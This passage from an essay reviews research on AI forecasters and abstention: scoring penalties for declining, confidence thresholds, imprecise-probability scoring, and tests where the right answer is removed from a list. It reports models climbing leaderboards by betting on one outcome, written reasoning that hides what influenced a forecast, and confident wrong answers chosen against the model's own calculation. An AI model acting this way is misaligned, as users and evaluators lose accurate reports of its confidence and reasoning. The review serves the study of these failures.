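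Tests on past events have further problems. Paleka and colleagues found that knowing when a test takes place can reveal answers. A model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 can infer that the answer is no, because a "yes" couldn't have been settled before 2026. Search results can also reflect later events, even when limited to older pages. When the researchers restricted a search for "Wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the virology institute that became famous only during the pandemic. Models can also copy human forecasts they find online, or climb a leaderboard by betting everything on one outcome of an election that affects many of the questions.

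Live tests avoid most of this leakage, but one of the flaws is especially serious for off-model events. Researchers who write questions from old news tend to ask about things that happened. One data set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question is a strong hint that the answer is yes. A question about flat fees would be the same kind of hint.

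### Answers missing from the model's own list

Open-ended questions avoid that hint because the model has to generate the possible answers itself. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, asking, for example, which court would hold a defendant's first hearing. They studied two models trained for forecasting and two general ones.

One of the forecasting models was overconfident. When it gave its answer a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. The best probe cut this model's calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, but it was no better than the stated probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the gain for this model came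 from correcting the overconfidence.

Given one right and one wrong answer, the stated probabilities of GLM-4.5-Air, one of the general models, ranked the right one higher 69% of the time. A probe of its internal activity did so 78% of the time. That activity therefore held information about the model's accuracy that its stated probabilities didn't reflect, which fits Yudkowsky's advice about unspoken judgement. But the probe had to learn from thousands of answers with known outcomes, and nobody has a set of similar answers for an unprecedented event. Even on questions from a different news source, the forecasting model's probe was much less well calibrated, with an error of 0.140.

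The written reasoning didn't always show what had influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the reasoning showed no corresponding change.

None of these tests isolates events missing from the model's own list of outcomes, though another experiment by Sarfati and colleagues comes closest. They made the larger forecasting model answer without reasoning and read off the answers it rated most probable. When its first choice was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from the candidates. Reasoning corrected only 4% of the wrong answers and led back to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

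They also took the eight most likely answers to each question, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and sorted the questions by how widely the probability was spread. In the third of questions with the least spread, the list put nearly all the probability on one answer and, because of the rescaling, none on answers outside the eight, yet the model was right only about 56% of the time. In the third with the most spread, the model was right 13% of the time even after reasoning. The spread therefore carries some information about when to distrust the list.

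The experiment doesn't show whether the model could have given a good probability for "none of these", because nobody asked it to. A direct test would have the model write its list and give a probability that the answer lies outside it. Once the outcomes of a few hundred questions were known, one could compare those probabilities with a simple default, such as the share of the model's earlier lists that had missed the answer.

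## Whether declining can be scored and rewarded

An AI that can decline without penalty can build a perfect record by answering only easy questions. But if declining is always penalized more than guessing, the AI will never decline, however little it knows. People who want a probability for every event worry more about evasion, while those who would sometimes withhold one think a well-chosen penalty for declining could prevent such evasion. These penalties are easy to calculate, but it is less clear whether they lead an AI to decline the right questions, or whether language models respond to them.

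### What silence should cost

Suppose the AI gets 1 point for correctly naming what will end the meter, loses k points for a wrong answer and gets 0 for silence. If its probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − k(1 − p), which is above 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 0.75 if it loses 3 and 0.9 if it loses 9. An AI that gives its answer a 0.6 probability of being right should therefore answer when a mistake loses 1 point and decline when it loses 3. Examiners can get the same effect by giving 0 points for a wrong answer and k/(1 + k) points for declining.

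A forecaster that reports a probability needs a different calculation. With a credence of p, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the penalty for declining is 0.16, the forecaster should answer when the expected penalty for answering, p(1 − p), is below 0.16. That means answering when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and declining in between. If the penalty for declining is above 0.25, a forecaster never has a reason to decline, and if there is no penalty, even a forecaster who is certain gains nothing by answering.

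The rule discourages answers when the outcome is uncertain, whatever the reason, but people who want forecasters to decline are mostly worried about thin evidence. Under this rule, the forecaster won't give a probability for a fair coin landing heads, even though it is exactly 0.5, but will give 0.03 for flat fees on almost no evidence.

One could instead score silence as if the AI had reported the investor's default. Suppose her default is 0.2 and the AI's credence is 0.5. By the AI's own estimate, the default has an expected Brier score of 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, against 0.25 for its own figure, so it should answer. Because the Brier score is proper, the AI should answer whenever its credence differs from the default at all. This rule therefore never gives an AI with a precise credence a reason to decline, while the fixed penalty of 0.16 would have led the AI to decline even when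 it could have improved on the investor's figure.

These rules depend on the AI's existing credence, so they can only make it act on doubts it already has. Suppose it thinks its three causes are the only ones and gives the rival 0.95. Even if a wrong answer loses 9 points, it should answer, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.9. If flat fees then end the product, it loses 9 points, but the rule gave it no reason to decline. A penalty of 100 would raise the threshold to 0.99 and make the AI decline many questions it would have got right, but it still wouldn't stop an AI that was 99.9% sure of an incomplete list. Repeated losses of this kind could teach the AI to distrust its lists, but that would take many settled questions whose answers were missing from the list.

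### How ordinary tests grade "I don't know"

Most tests of language models set k at 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. They argue that this helps to explain why models keep hallucinating (confidently stating plausible falsehoods). Declining always scores 0 under such grading, while any answer that might be right has an expected score above 0, so a model always scores higher on average by guessing.

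"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under right-or-wrong grading, guessing has a higher expected score than declining. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training methods and models, so a method that makes a model decline when it doesn't know the answer can appear to make the model worse.

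Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. They want to add these targets to the benchmarks that developers already care about, since a separate test of honesty would have little influence alongside a dozen tests that reward guessing. Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer, because otherwise a bold model and a cautious one may each do better under a different penalty, with neither better overall.

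In the published version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how grading affects whether a simple precaution looks worthwhile. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. When the questions stated a penalty for mistakes, the precaution improved every model's score.

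This is good evidence that grading can make a useful precaution look harmful, but weaker evidence that new grading would produce more honest models, because nobody retrained a model under the new rules. Grading also isn't the only cause of guessing. Kalai and colleagues analyze early training with the same Good-Turing idea that the naturalist used for her butterflies. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished early training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, before any benchmark has rewarded it for guessing.

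In the meter case, a confidence target would at least let the AI say "I don't know" without scoring lower than a model that guesses. The target would help only if the AI doubted its answer.

### Whether stated penalties change behaviour

Confidence targets assume that models adjust to a stated penalty, but several tests suggest that they mostly don't. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RiskEval, a test that gives a model the penalty for a wrong answer and lets it answer or abstain. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, and telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

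Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, by applying the k/(1 + k) threshold to each model's stated confidence and discarding answers that fell below it. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The scores are averages over penalties of 10 or more, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

| Model | Score when the model decides | Score when the threshold decides |
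|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 (just below) |

All ten models scored higher this way, so their stated confidence held information that they weren't using. But all ten still scored below 0, which is worse than declining every question, because their confidence was too high for even the correct threshold to filter out enough wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 0.89, with a calibration error of about 0.5.

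*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar result for 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. With penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

In another test, the four models Kalai and colleagues evaluated did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored worse than a model that always abstains. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) set multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their scores. They chose better when the test split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

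The wording may explain part of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues mostly offered credit for abstaining, whereas RiskEval described a penalty for mistakes. The two are mathematically equivalent, but one study of selective answering found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty. Wording probably isn't the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues got results similar to their main test in a small check that used penalties, and the two studies also used different questions.

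*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of wording from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

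Without the added line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed. This happened on up to 40% of a model's questions. Someone who counted only the abstentions at 0.75 might have concluded that the added line made the models obey the rule.

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. Moon tested this by showing models their own answer and the probability that it was correct. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the small models averaged 0.04 when told this probability. Two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention hardly changed with the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. A lack of self-knowledge therefore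 doesn't fully explain why these models fail to follow the threshold. They are all much smaller than the leading models, so the results may not carry over.

A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead. In Moon's version, the model first judges whether its answer is true. A separate program corrects that judgement using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if the corrected probability is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat the prompt with the added line. But when Moon made the correction with one set of trivia questions and applied it to a more obscure set, the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining. The investor's question differs even more from any set of questions with known answers than one trivia set does from another.

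### Training with penalties

Models can learn to abstain if training itself includes a penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model got 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and it lost k points for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy for each value of k.

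| Penalty in training (k) | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never abstained, and got about 15% of puzzles wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Abstained on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, with under 2% wrong |
| 10 | Abstained on nearly all hard puzzles, with under 1% wrong |
| 20 | Abstained on everything |

In the last row, the model resorted to abstaining, which is what people who always want a number worry about. This resulted from a high penalty for wrong answers rather than from the lack of a penalty for abstaining. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles early in training, but later resumed answering them and ended up abstaining on about 10%. In the middle rows, the penalty worked as intended, and the model learned to abstain mainly where it was likely to be wrong.

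The method also worked on competition mathematics, though the effect was smaller. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model abstained on about a third of the problems. But a model trained for one penalty doesn't work well under another. The puzzle model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when wrong answers weren't penalized and −2.36 when each one was penalized 20 points. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not perform as well as the models trained separately for each penalty.

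Moon found that a model's trained tendency to decline can also depend on irrelevant wording. A model trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should have made it answer more. At 0.75 it answered 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to over 90%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still removed most of its tendency to decline.

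An AI could learn in this way to decline to answer questions like the investor's if there were thousands of them with checkable answers. Puzzles and trivia come with answers, but a forecast about the meter can't be checked for four years. The training set would also need plenty of cases in which the real cause was missing from the AI's list. Otherwise the AI would learn to decline when it was hard to choose between the listed causes, and would stay confident when the choice seemed easy but the real cause wasn't listed.

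### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

So far the AI has had a single credence to compare with a threshold. If it has a range of 0.1 to 0.8 for an unlisted cause and the threshold is 0.5, it can't tell which side it is on. The obvious ways to score a reported range fail, although letting the AI report one would be simpler.

The investor could apply the Brier score to whichever figure in the range turns out best. The range 0.1 to 0.8 then scores 0.04 if an unlisted cause ends the meter and 0.01 if a listed one does. But this rewards evasion, because "0 to 1" scores a perfect 0 either way and everyone would report that. If she instead uses whichever figure turns out worst, the range scores 0.81 or 0.64. The AI would then do better to say 0.5, which scores 0.25 either way, even though that figure is falsely precise.

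In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) study rules for scoring a forecaster who reports a range of probabilities. They call a rule proper if an honest report has an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the forecaster's range. The rule is strictly proper if the honest report is also strictly better under at least one of those probabilities. They prove that if the forecaster doesn't know how the reader will use the range, no rule is strictly proper, and a proper rule must give every report the same score.

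For a single event, the idea of the proof can be shown with an AI that knows nothing, so its honest range is 0 to 1. At a probability of 1, only the score if the event happens matters, and at 0, only the score if it doesn't happen matters. Because the range includes both, a proper rule must score "0 to 1" at least as well as every other report, whether or not the event happens.

Now take a second AI with a credence of exactly 0.6. Under a proper rule, it must not expect to gain by saying "0 to 1" instead. But "0 to 1" does at least as well as "0.6" whatever happens. The second AI has nothing to gain from switching only if the two reports get identical scores in both cases. The same argument works for 0.3, for "0.1 to 0.8" and for almost any other report, so they all score the same. (The exceptions are flat claims of 0 or 1, which a rule could still punish when they are wrong.)

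Other researchers had already proved similar results, and some philosophers think these results reflect the nature of imprecise belief rather than a fault in scoring. An AI that holds a range of probabilities for an event can't rank two reports if one looks better at 0.1 and the other at 0.8, and both values are in its range. It needs some other way to choose between them, because neither its evidence nor an ordinary score provides one.

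### Choosing how to use the range afterwards

Singh and colleagues therefore bring in the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the investor announces that she will act on the midpoint of whatever range she gets, and will pay the AI a share of her profit. The AI now has no reason to mislead her. But 0.45 leads her to the same action as 0.1 to 0.8, so the AI has no reason to report the range either. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem remains for any single announced method of choosing an action from a range, provided the method respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever that action is better under every probability in the range.

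Their solution is to announce several methods, with the chance of each, and to draw one only after the forecast is in. In the simplest version, the investor promises to toss a coin and use the lower figure if it lands heads and the upper one if it lands tails. Suppose the AI's reward is the Brier score of the figure she uses. The AI works out its expected score using its own lower probability, 0.1, for heads and its own upper probability, 0.8, for tails. If it reports 0.45 for both figures, it expects to lose an extra (0.45 − 0.1)² ≈ 0.12 on heads and (0.8 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.12 on tails. Reporting 0.1 to 0.8 avoids both losses, so the honest range is now the best report.

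One coin is enough for a range with two ends, but for larger sets of probability functions, Singh and colleagues draw at random from all the weighted averages of the set's extreme members. They prove that honesty is then strictly best, provided every weighting has some chance of being drawn and the reader's best action is different for every probability. An investor deciding only whether to buy a $300 policy doesn't meet the second condition, because she would act the same way at 0.4 as at 0.8. To meet it, she would have to score the AI on a finer choice, such as how much insurance to buy.

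The proof also assumes that the AI uses the investor's method, judging heads by its lower figure and tails by its upper one, but the payment doesn't require this. An AI that judged both by its midpoint would report 0.45 and expect to do better.

This is a serious problem for training, because a model learns from the scores it actually gets. Suppose unlisted causes end 45% of products like the meter. Over many products, a model that reports 0.1 to 0.8 will score 0.12 worse on average than one that reports 0.45, whichever way the coins land. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, would narrow the range until both ends reached 0.45. That is fine if the training cases resemble the next product, but the AI gave a range because it didn't know whether they did.

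To keep the ends of the range apart, the training would have to include the disagreement in the evidence. For example, a developer could collect records from several industries without knowing which one the meter most resembles, then flip a coin. On heads, the developer would score the model's lower figure on the industry where unlisted causes were rarest, and on tails, its upper figure on the industry where they were most common. The ends of the range would settle at those two rates. The developer would also have to disclose the method to the model in advance but keep the coin flip unpredictable, since otherwise the model could tailor its report to the figure that counts. This would reward an honest range, but the developer's choice of industries would largely determine its width.

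Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work. In the meantime, developers can get ranges without rewarding them. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes the common method of taking several predictors and using the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives. The width of the range depends on how much the predictors disagree. If none of them includes flat fees as a possibility, they may all give the cheaper rival a probability between 0.58 and 0.62, and the investor will get a narrow range even though the correct answer is missing from the list.

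## Whether language models notice that the right answer is missing

Researchers can imitate an off-model event by deleting the right answer from a multiple-choice question. The remaining options form a hypothesis space that excludes the truth, and the researchers can tell immediately whether a language model detects the omission.

The imitation is imperfect because the tester knows the answer, and the model may too. A model that works out that a sum comes to 12 can notice that 12 isn't among the options. The investor's AI hadn't thought of flat fees, so it couldn't notice that they were missing from its three causes. These experiments therefore test an easier skill than the meter requires. A model that fails them would probably miss flat fees too, but one that passes may only be good at comparing a list with an answer it already has.

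### Wrong choices on problems the model can solve

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) used mathematics questions with ten options. They began with 1,237 and dropped 119 that had a doubtful answer key or more than one acceptable answer. For example, one question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and listed both 1:4 and 15:60, so deleting one would have left the other. They deleted the correct option from the remaining 1,118 questions. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and it told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. No answer could earn the 4 points, but mentioning them avoided revealing the deletion.

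A model might choose a wrong option because it can't solve the problem, so Kim and Jung also looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three attempts with the full list. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Accuracy with the full list | Chose a wrong option after the deletion | Same, on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
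| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The other four models' rates in the third column were also between 9.9% and 52.2%. Inability to solve the problems explains little of this for the stronger models, since their rates barely drop in the last column. Accuracy with the full list is also a poor predictor of how often a model chooses a wrong option after the right answer is deleted. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are less than two points apart in accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option almost twice as often after the deletion. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort, so it might do better with more time.

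Two of GPT-5-mini's answers show how this happens. It calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.582, found that no option matched, and chose 1.618 because it was closest. Another question amounts to asking how many guests a party needs to guarantee that either three of them all know one another or two are strangers. The model calculated 3 and wrote that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a similar problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that 6 must be the intended answer. Here the model noticed that the answer was missing but gave the list more weight than its own calculation. An AI that did the same with the meter could think of flat fees and still tell the investor to worry about a rival.

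### How far the scoring excuses the models

A right answer earned four times as much as a wrong one lost, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 20%. This low threshold may excuse some of the wrong choices, since exam questions do contain misprints. If GPT-5-mini assigned a 25% probability to the party question being a garbled version of the similar problem, then answering 6 was worthwhile.

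But that excuse is weak. With nine options left, a blind guess has at most an 11% chance of being right, so a model that can only guess should abstain. It seems implausible that 1.618 had a 20% chance of being the correct value of a sum the model had just calculated as 1.582. The prompt also told the model to abstain if no choice was correct.

Kim and Jung also tried penalties of half a point and 2 points, which move the threshold to 11% and 33%. If many of the wrong choices had been bets with a chance of success between those figures, they should have become rarer as the penalty rose. On reliably solved questions, GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% at the lowest, middle and highest penalties. The other models' rates changed about as little. Either the models rated their choices as quite likely to be right, or they weren't working out the odds. The RiskEval results,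 with penalties of up to 100 points, make the second explanation more plausible.

The wording of the instruction made a much bigger difference. When the prompt gave only the scores, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it could reliably solve. Telling it to abstain if unsure barely changed the rate (32.5%), perhaps because it had high confidence in its mathematics. Telling it to abstain if none of the choices was correct reduced the rate to 9.1%. That instruction worked best for all six models in this comparison, so an investor who adds a similar sentence to her question may get a better answer.

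Kim and Jung also tested two models on 340 questions from a range of subjects. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, and 42.2% of the time on questions it had reliably answered before. The scoring justifies guessing more easily here because only three options were left. A blind guess was worthwhile if the model thought the list had more than a 60% chance of containing the right answer, since a third of 60% is 20%, the break-even chance of being right. A model may also have answered the original question by recognising the right option rather than knowing the answer in advance. It would then have had no answer of its own to compare with the shortened list.

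### Plausible wrong options

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found a similar difference between subjects. They took questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and replaced the right answer with "None of the above". Average accuracy across 28 models fell from 74% to 35%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, average accuracy was 67%, so the phrase itself was not the main difficulty. In a separate part of the study, replacing the right answer reduced the accuracy of one small model, Llama 3 8B, from 63.2% to 28.5%.

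The drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in college mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model calculates the answer to a mathematics problem before looking for it among the options, but has to compare the options with one another in business ethics. The best of several bad options can then look like the answer. These models are now old, and some of their choices may have been defensible, because GPT-4o had selected the questions where "None of the above" would make sense, and people agreed with its selections only 72% of the time on a sample of 200. Students also find such questions harder. In an earlier experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average scores fell from 61% to 42%.

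In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. On some lists, the only correct option was "none of the above". The table shows how often each model chose it.

| Model | Random passages | Passages on a related subject | Articles of a human rights convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 84% | 37% |
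| Liquid d1 | 100% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 100% | 79% | 17% |

In the first two columns, the model had to find passages that would help answer a factual question. A model can reject random passages without knowing the answer, because they have nothing to do with the question. Related passages are harder to reject. For example, when the question is which of two tennis players is older, most of the wrong passages are about tournaments one of them played in. Rates for lists of random software tools were 93 to 98%, much like those in the first column.

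The comparison between the first two columns is good evidence that plausible wrong options make models less likely to notice that the right answer is missing. The legal column is harder to interpret. The model read the facts of a case and had to choose which articles the case violated, and in these 153 cases the right answer was none of them. Choosing "none of the above" there requires a legal judgement. A model could get it wrong by misreading the law, even if it would otherwise reject a list with no right answer, so plausible options may not explain the whole drop.

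In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of plausible wrong options from the effect of a long list. They combined the 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. Five models averaged 60% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages, keeping the list the same length, accuracy rose to 84%. The list always contained the right answers, so the experiment shows only that plausible wrong options make recognition harder. This is still relevant to missing answers, because a model has to recognise that every option is wrong before it can reject the list.

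The investor's question is like the harder lists. Cheaper rivals, safety recalls and lost suppliers can all cause a product to be discontinued, and nothing about them suggests that another cause is missing.

### Whether the prompt mentions a missing answer

Eltahir and colleagues also deleted two of the five right answers and compared three ways of allowing a model to answer "none". The first listed "none of these" as an option. The second kept the questions separate but mentioned in the instructions that "none" was allowed, and the third gave the same instruction with the pooled list. The table shows how often three of their eleven models gave an answer other than "none" when the right answer was missing.

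| Model | Printed option | Instruction, separate questions | Instruction, pooled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 78% | 99% |

The models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand, which probably made them worse. Even so, the format can greatly change how capable a model appears, so a rate means little without a description of the prompt. Printing the option also made ten of the eleven models more likely to reject lists that contained the answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 14% of answerable questions with the pooled list and 27% with the printed option.

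The investor's question didn't say that the model could reject the list. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included that situation in a study of questions about videos. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the answer was missing 61% of the time when given an option for saying so, 53% when given an instruction instead, and only 1.4% when given neither. Without such a hint, no model did so more than 2.4% of the time on either of the study's two tests under the standard prompt. That prompt asked for the letter of one of the options, so the low rates may partly reflect models following instructions. Even so, an investor who asked "which of these three?" could get an answer with no warning that the right one was missing.

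Asking for step-by-step reasoning about each option raised one model's detection rate, Qwen3-VL's, from 17% to 48% with the printed option. It helped very little when the prompt gave no hint, and the detection rate there was only 4.4%. As the researchers gave models more video frames, accuracy on ordinary questions rose, but the models became less likely to notice a missing answer.

Choosing "none of the above" doesn't prove that a model noticed the right answer was missing. *RealFin* (2026), a study of financial questions, found that some models scored fairly well on questions where "none of the above" was correct, but gave explanations that didn't support that choice. A test of whether a model declines when it should therefore needs to check the explanation as well as the choice.

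### Confidence and unexpressed mass

Even when a model chooses a wrong option, a drop in its confidence would be a useful warning. But in the video study, Wang and colleagues found that the probability six models gave to their chosen option stayed close to its usual level when the right answer was removed. The models mostly gave "None of the above" a probability near zero.

The decision models were also confident in wrong options. On the legal lists with no right answer and no "none of the above", they gave their top choice an average probability between 0.83 and 0.87. Like the investor's AI that gave a rival 0.6, these models have to divide a total probability of 1 among the listed options.

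GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused to give any probabilities. It refused 46% of the lists of random options but only about 4% of other lists, excluding lists of identical options. When Munot added a "none of the above" option to one refused request and resent it, the model answered. The model may therefore have refused because the options didn't fit the question. But it gave no reason for refusing, and it rarely refused the plausible lists where a warning would have been most useful.

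Models that write text have a further source of information, because they give some probability to every possible next word, including words that match none of the listed answers. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, groups phrases that mean the same thing and puts irrelevant, ambiguous and out-of-scope wording in a category called "unexpressed". The total probability of that category is the unexpressed mass. Suppose the investor's AI is about to complete the sentence "The product will end because of", with these probabilities:

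| Possible continuation | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "a cheaper rival", "a competitor" | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| "a safety recall" | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| "losing its chip supplier" | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | left out |

Dividing the first three probabilities by their total of 0.8 gives the familiar 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the investor never learns about the remaining 0.2.

That 0.20 is the probability that the AI gives a reply outside the listed groups, which is different from its credence in the catch-all. "Anything else" might include "new electricity tariffs", which is an unlisted cause, but also "many different factors", which names no cause, and "a copycat product", which means a cheaper rival but wasn't among the wordings counted in that group. The total also depends on the prompt, whereas a credence in the catch-all should change only with the evidence. If the investor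 tells the AI to reply only with A, B or C, the total may fall almost to zero, though the AI has learned nothing about what could end the meter.

The unexpressed mass is still useful as a warning about the rescaled figures. Dixon proves that if errors in measuring and grouping the phrases add up to at most e, and the listed answers have a total probability of at least m, the errors in the rescaled figures add up to at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, that limit is 0.075 when the listed answers total 0.8 and 0.30 when they total only 0.2. Dixon recommends adding more phrases or rejecting the estimate when the total is too low. A developer could also read the most likely phrases in the "anything else" row, since one of them might name a cause that belongs on the list.

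### Results on newer models

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at high reasoning effort. They wrote 194 questions from the findings of Arctic research papers, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one.

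When the right answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36 to 48% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

Someone who saw only that Astra abstained on 74% of the questions with no right answer might think it was good at noticing. The scores that Wilcox and colleagues report imply roughly this breakdown:

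| ChatGPT Astra | Right answer listed | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 63% | 74% |
| Chose the right answer | 34% | not possible |
| Chose a wrong answer | 3% | 26% |

Astra's judgement about when to answer was reliable only when the right answer was on the list. In that case, about nine in ten of the answers it chose to give were correct, which would give a user good reason to trust it. When the right answer was removed, Astra still answered 26% of the questions, and all of those answers were wrong.

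These questions are closer to the meter than the mathematics problems are, because the models often couldn't work out the answer. That also makes abstention harder to interpret. Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake when the right answer is listed, but a model that has never come across a finding about Arctic soil may be wise to abstain. It would abstain for the same reason after the right answer was deleted, without noticing that anything was missing. "I abstain from answering" could mean either "I don't know which of these is right" or "none of these is right", and the investor would need to know which one the AI meant.

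## Whether models can learn to tell unanswerable from uncertain

The investor's next step after an AI abstains depends on why it abstained. A better model or more research could help if the AI's answer might be wrong, but not if the available information can't support any answer. In that case, she should ask something else. To decline well, an AI therefore needs a signal for whether a question is answerable, separate from its confidence in its answer.

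If a model can't tell unanswerable questions from uncertain ones, people who always want a number can argue that its refusals are arbitrary and its numbers would be more useful. Those who think an AI should sometimes decline need evidence that models can make this distinction or learn to make it.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) divides research on abstention along the same lines, into studies of whether a question is inherently answerable and studies of whether a particular model will answer it correctly. A model can get better at judging its own answers without getting better at recognizing unanswerable questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a selector that chooses which factual questions Qwen3-14B should answer. On trivia, the selector let the model answer more questions at a lower error rate than a threshold on calibrated confidence did. But trivia questions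 have answers, so this result doesn't show whether the selector could recognize unanswerable ones.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, along with answerable questions for comparison. It describes six kinds of unanswerable question, shown here with examples about the meter.

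| Kind | Example |
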